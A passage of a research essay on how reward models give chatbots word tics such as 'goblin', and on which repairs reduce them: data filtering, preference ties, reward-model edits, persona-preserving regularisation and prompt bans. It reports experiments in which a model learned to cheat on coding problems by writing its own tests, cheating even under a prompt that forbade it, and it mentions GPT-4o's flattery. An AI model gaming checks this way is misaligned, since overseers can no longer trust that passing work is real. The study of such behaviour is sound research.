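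A common habit is also easier to measure than a rare word. If a confident tone rises from 10% of answers to 12%, a sample of 4,000 answers from each model is enough to put the difference at 2.9 standard errors. The same result for "goblin" required 100,000. But someone has to decide to measure confidence and find a reliable way to do it.

The argument is stronger for a habit that is both rare and hard to define. A text search for "goblin" makes almost no mistakes. But if a judging model looks for an odd way of framing a question and wrongly flags 1% of answers, the false alarms far outnumber the real cases. Detecting a rise in the real habit from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000 at 2.9 standard errors would then take more than five million answers from each model. Even that assumes the judge's error rate stays constant, because a drift from 1% to 1.02% would look the same as the real change.

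The tests above can find a bias in a reward model, but they don't trace it from the reward into the habits of a deployed chatbot. OpenAI did this for the goblins, with the gaps described earlier, and more tentatively for GPT-4o's flattery. The word "goblin" probably helped more with tracing the problem than with noticing it, because the same search worked on live traffic, training rollouts and SFT data.

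### Tics that nobody has traced

A tic can remain unexplained even when it is easy to search for. "Delve" is the most famous example, and there seems to be no public audit of the rewards that OpenAI used when ChatGPT acquired it. *Not X, but When* found that some online models overuse a stock construction in Mandarin, and there seems to be no public audit of the rewards used for those models either.

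Outsiders could use open reward models to score pairs of Mandarin answers, with and without the construction. If the answers with the construction consistently scored higher, that would show that ordinary preference data can produce such a reward. It wouldn't show that a particular developer's reward model also scores them higher, and only the developer can run the comparison on that model.

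## Which repairs work, and what do they leave behind?

Developers can try to reduce a word habit by changing the training data, the reward model, the policy's training, or the finished model's instructions. Several repairs greatly reduce the feature they target. In one test, a repair cut mentions of goblins from 39.4% to 4.5% of answers under prompts other than the training prompt, but the model kept the habit under the training prompt itself. It is less clear how removing only mentions of goblins affects mentions of gremlins.

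| Repair | What the developer must retrain | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out examples with the word | The policy | A reward that still favours the word |
| Add pairs in which the word loses | The reward model and the policy | A dislike of the word where it belongs |
| Add ties | The reward model and the policy | Any feature without ties of its own |
| Edit the reward model's internal values | The policy | Biases entangled with quality |
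| Penalise changes to the default persona | The policy | The habit under its training prompt |
| Forbid the word in the system prompt | Nothing | The habit in the weights |

### Filtering out the word

A word filter removes training examples that contain listed words. OpenAI filtered its data for creature words after it found the goblin reward, but has published no figures on the filter's effect.

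Searching the training data for listed words takes little effort, but it also catches answers about folklore and games, where "goblin" is appropriate. A filter that included "frog" would have removed mostly legitimate uses from OpenAI's data. The model would still have learned the word in pretraining, but it would see fewer examples of when to use it. A longer list would remove more of these examples.

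The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of data. In SFT data, a filter removes examples that the model would otherwise imitate. In preference data, dropping every pair that mentions a goblin leaves the reward model with no evidence about the word. This doesn't set the reward for goblins to zero, because the score will then depend on other sources, such as the language model the reward model was built from. Christian and colleagues found that this language model can pass on preferences for particular words. Some traits can also pass to a new model through text that never mentions them.

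### Pairs in which the word loses

A developer can instead add preference data that teaches the reward model about the word. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on the five features they had tested, including jargon and vagueness. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original verdict. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones.

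Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-like structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the new pairs corrected for a bias the models didn't have.

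This overcorrection follows from the design. Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for quality and *b* points for mentioning a goblin. In each new pair, the winner has the quality and the loser mentions the goblin, so the predicted probability of the correct verdict is σ(a − b). Training can raise this probability by making *b* more negative, and nothing in the new pairs stops *b* from falling below zero. A reward model trained this way might penalize an answer about Tolkien for mentioning a goblin.

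### Ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature. The developer labels either one the winner with equal probability. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. Its slope is ½ tanh(m/2), or about 0.05 when the gap is 0.2 and 0.38 when it is 2. The correction therefore weakens as the gap closes and stops at zero, so a tie teaches indifference to the feature, where the losing pairs can teach dislike.

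The slope also shows why some ties are more useful than others. If the model already scores the two answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing. In Selective Tie Learning, Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model without ties, measure its score gap on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this choice gives the largest expected reduction in reliance on the spurious feature among methods that choose ties using only the gaps. The proof covers small changes to a model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, so only experiments support using the method on real language models.

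Moya and colleagues experimented with emojis, which are fairly close to a word habit. They took pairs of safe and unsafe answers and inserted copies of one emoji, usually more in the safe answer. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by DPO to prefer the safe answers, then tested it on pairs where the safe answer usually had fewer emojis. They made ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy of itself without emojis.

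With 500 selected ties, the model preferred the safe answer in 68.4% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a task about recommending hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Selection helps, but 68.4% is only a partial repair, since guessing would give 50%. The test measures only which of two given answers the model prefers, not how often it would write emojis itself.

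Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data and how many to use. For the goblin habit, a developer could create a tie by pairing an answer that calls a bug a goblin with a copy that uses an equally playful image. Someone would have to judge whether the two images are equally good, which depends on the prompt. In an answer about a child's medicine, the goblin makes the answer worse, so calling that pair a tie would train the reward model on a false label.

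### Removing a direction from the reward model

Other repairs change how an existing reward model reads an answer, without retraining it. Fein and colleagues call theirs mechanistic reward shaping. They collect the reward model's final hidden state h for answers with a feature and for matching answers without it. Subtracting one average from the other, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction p associated with the feature. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

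h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the repair removes all of h's component along p. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, as it is in many reward models, the repair subtracts α(w · p)(p · h) from it. An answer therefore loses or gains points depending on how strongly it shows the feature and the weight the reward model gives that direction.

Fein and colleagues applied this to biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though their statistical test rules out only a loss of five points or more.

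They also tested the length repair by choosing the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On general instructions, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the quality of the chosen answers improved for four of five reward models. On school mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They built a new direction for the general instructions instead of reusing one from mathematics, so a developer may need a separate direction for each kind of text.

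The method can also remove useful information. Removing directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence level and actual correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The method failed on sycophancy because reducing agreement with users' mistakes also reduced agreement when the users were right. Fein and colleagues also consider a preference for particular models' styles too complex for this repair. A preference for a single word looks more like a preference for length than like sycophancy, but they didn't test one.

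### Switching off features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to edit the reward model's features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in two versions, one with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists, and one without. The researchers looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. Whenever the reward model read an answer, they set the top ten to zero and rebuilt the model's internal values from the remaining features.

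In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the better formatting. After the repair, the average accuracy of six reward models on these comparisons rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. In the easy comparisons, where formatting favours the correct answer, it fell from 88.1% to 83.0%. When both answers had the same formatting, it fell by one point.

Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, because formatting had been helping the reward models get the right answer. But a reward model that ignored presentation should do about equally well on the easy and hard comparisons, and the repair shrank the gap between them by only about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in style other than Markdown.

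A smaller test involved polite phrases, which are closer to a word habit. Adding them to the wrong answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off autoencoder features related to politeness raised it to 66.0%. The same approach might work for "goblin" if the autoencoder has a feature for it.

Sun and colleagues' claim that a repair needs a sparse autoencoder is too strong. When they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain text directly from the internal values, accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, which leaves the difference between two answers unchanged at that layer. Fein and colleagues instead removed each answer's own component along the direction and lost less than one point on a different benchmark.

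Sun and colleagues tested only the reward model's scores, and Fein and colleagues went no further than using the scores to choose among finished answers. Neither set of results shows what a policy would learn from the repaired scores.

### Keeping the default persona unchanged

Persona-preserving regularisation acts on the policy. It allows the model to learn a habit under one prompt and penalises changes to its answers under another. For SFT, Zhao and colleagues minimise

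L(θ) = −E[log f_θ(y | s_train, x)] + E[KL(f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x))].

Here f_θ is the model in training and f₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The first term is ordinary SFT under the training prompt s_train. The second compares the two models' answers under a reference prompt s_ref. Zhao and colleagues use the default for s_ref, with no added system prompt. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which limits how far the policy changes under the same prompt used for the reward, this term limits change under a prompt where the developer wants none.

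They tested it on the goblin habit with the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where it had spread widely. They also tried a simpler version called replay, which mixes the original model's default answers into the training data.

| Model | Method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT alone | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With the KL term | 61.0% | 4.5% |
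| Qwen3-4B | With replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT alone | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the KL term | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

On Qwen, narrowness rose from 16.6 to 56.5 points. The penalty applied to only one prompt, but mentions fell across a varied set of other prompts. Replay worked slightly better than the KL term and requires only extra training examples.

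The remaining 4.5% would still be a conspicuous habit, more than three times the highest rate consistent with OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT outside the Nerdy persona (about one answer in 78). The penalty is also weak against rare words. If the original model never mentions goblins and the new one mentions them in a share q of its default answers, the KL divergence is at least −log(1 − q). This minimum is 0.51 when q is 40%, but only 0.046 at 4.5% and 0.001 at 0.1%. The experiment shows that the method can contain a very common habit, but gives little evidence about whether it would stop a rare one from quadrupling.

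Penalizing a model for departing from a frozen copy also preserves whatever the copy already does. ChatGPT mentioned gremlins before anyone measured the habit, so a penalty based on a copy that already had the habit would preserve it.

A habit confined to certain prompts may be harder to find, because a tester who never tries those prompts could easily miss it. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to give risky financial advice under four unusual system prompts, then measured how often it gave harmful answers to other kinds of question. The KL term cut the average rate of harmful answers under other prompts from 41.5% to 3.1%, but the rate under the training prompts stayed near 60%.

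### The same idea in reinforcement learning

For RL, Zhao and colleagues add a similar penalty with the two models reversed:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ; s_train) + w · E[KL(f_θ(· | s_ref, x, y) ‖ f₀(· | s_ref, x, y))].

The current policy writes the answers y under the reference prompt, so the penalty applies to new behaviour that the original model would rarely have produced. The method was tested with w = 0.05 on the programming problems where Qwen3-4B could cheat by writing its own test function. The table averages the results over four system prompts, including one that forbids cheating.

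| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| RL alone | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| RL with a standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| RL with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Persona-preserving regularisation was the only repair that both prevented cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. The standard KL penalty prevented cheating just as well, but the model learned little from the training. Inoculation prompting left most of the cheating in place.

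Its advantage over the standard penalty is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference of about four points is six problems out of 150, and accuracy varied by one to four points between the three runs of each method. The comparison also used only one weight for the standard penalty, and a smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less.

Cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the new penalty doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the policy less likely to find the loophole by chance, so RL had little cheating to reinforce. This may not carry over to goblins. The untrained model never used the loophole, but ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins, so a reward that favoured them could have reinforced those mentions. Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on a word that RL rewards.

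### Telling the model not to say it

An instruction such as OpenAI's ban on mentioning goblins in Codex takes effect at once and needs no training. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who removes the instruction, or uses the model through a service without it, gets the old habit back.

OpenAI hasn't published counts of goblin mentions with and without the ban. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. Acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests lowered acceptance to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

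In the cheating experiment, after RL alone, the model cheated more often under a prompt that forbade cheating than with no system prompt. A ban on mentioning goblins should be easier to follow, because a model can recognise a word more reliably than it can recognise cheating, but this result is a reason to count the mentions that remain.

The ban also needs an exception for legitimate uses, as in OpenAI's version, so the model has to judge relevance each time. If the model applies the exception too narrowly, a programmer writing a fantasy game may get evasive comments about the monsters.

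### Does the pressure move somewhere else?

The main objection to repairing one feature at a time is that the policy may exploit a different one instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that spurious features correlate with one another, so removing the reward for one can push the policy towards the rest. (Fein and Lamparth also led the work on mechanistic reward shaping.)

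Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained by RL with a strong public reward model, and λ points were subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens. There were four runs at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. The table gives the results for 0 and 8.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
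| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-RL levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair worked.

The result doesn't fully establish the mechanism. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the policy may have become more confident once length no longer raised its reward. But hedges also add words, so a length penalty could remove them directly, however the reward model scored confidence. The repair did unintended damage under both explanations, but only the first involves optimisation pressure shifting from one rewarded feature to another.

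Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and the correction often made the length bias within prompts worse. On general instructions, the correlation within prompts became negative for all four of the newer reward models, and for three of them it was also larger in size than before. On school mathematics, it grew for all four. The damage to the final answers was less consistent, since the quality of the chosen general answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

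Lamparth and colleagues show mathematically why ordinary tests can miss such failures. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test data, but a different policy before RL. Every score computed on the test data is identical across the four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet after training, the repair succeeds in the first case, succeeds while another bias changes in the second, causes a harmful or useless substitution in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. The proof applies to a simplified setting and does not establish how often this happens.

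To tell the cases apart, a developer has to compare answers from policies trained with and without the repair, and measure both quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such repairs and found none that reported all of this. Twelve showed that the trained policy or selected answers improved, but did not check a stated set of other biases.

### Would gremlins replace goblins?

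Lamparth and colleagues measured length, confidence and sycophancy, not the use of particular words. None of the experiments above removes one word and counts its near-synonyms, but the formula for the ideal policy gives an idea of what to expect.

Suppose a policy mentions a goblin in 1% of its answers, a gremlin in 1% and a troll in 1%, never two in the same answer. The reward adds 0.2 points for any of them. The developer then removes the bonus for goblins only and retrains from the same starting point.

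| β | Bonus for | Goblin | Gremlin | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three | 6.2% | 6.2% | 18.6% |
| 0.1 | Gremlins and trolls | 0.9% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| 0.04 | All three | 27% | 27% | 82% |
| 0.04 | Gremlins and trolls | 0.3% | 38% | 75% |

When creatures are fairly uncommon in answers, removing goblins hardly increases mentions of gremlins, which stay about as frequent as the reward had already made them. But when most answers contain a creature, gremlins and trolls replace most of the missing goblins. Substitution is therefore a greater risk under a persona like Nerdy than in ordinary answers.

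In real training, discouraging "goblin" might lead the policy to use "gremlin" instead, or it might make both words less common because they share weights. OpenAI's list of tic words already included several other creatures, which suggests that the habit covered a family of related words. The list isn't evidence of substitution, because OpenAI found those words before its repairs could have had any effect.

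Removing the whole family of words would be safer than removing one, but a reward for playfulness would then favour other jokes. The developer of a playful persona wants that, as long as the policy doesn't start overusing another word. To check, the developer could compare how often each word appears in answers from policies trained with the original and the repaired reward. Counting only "goblin" would miss a replacement.
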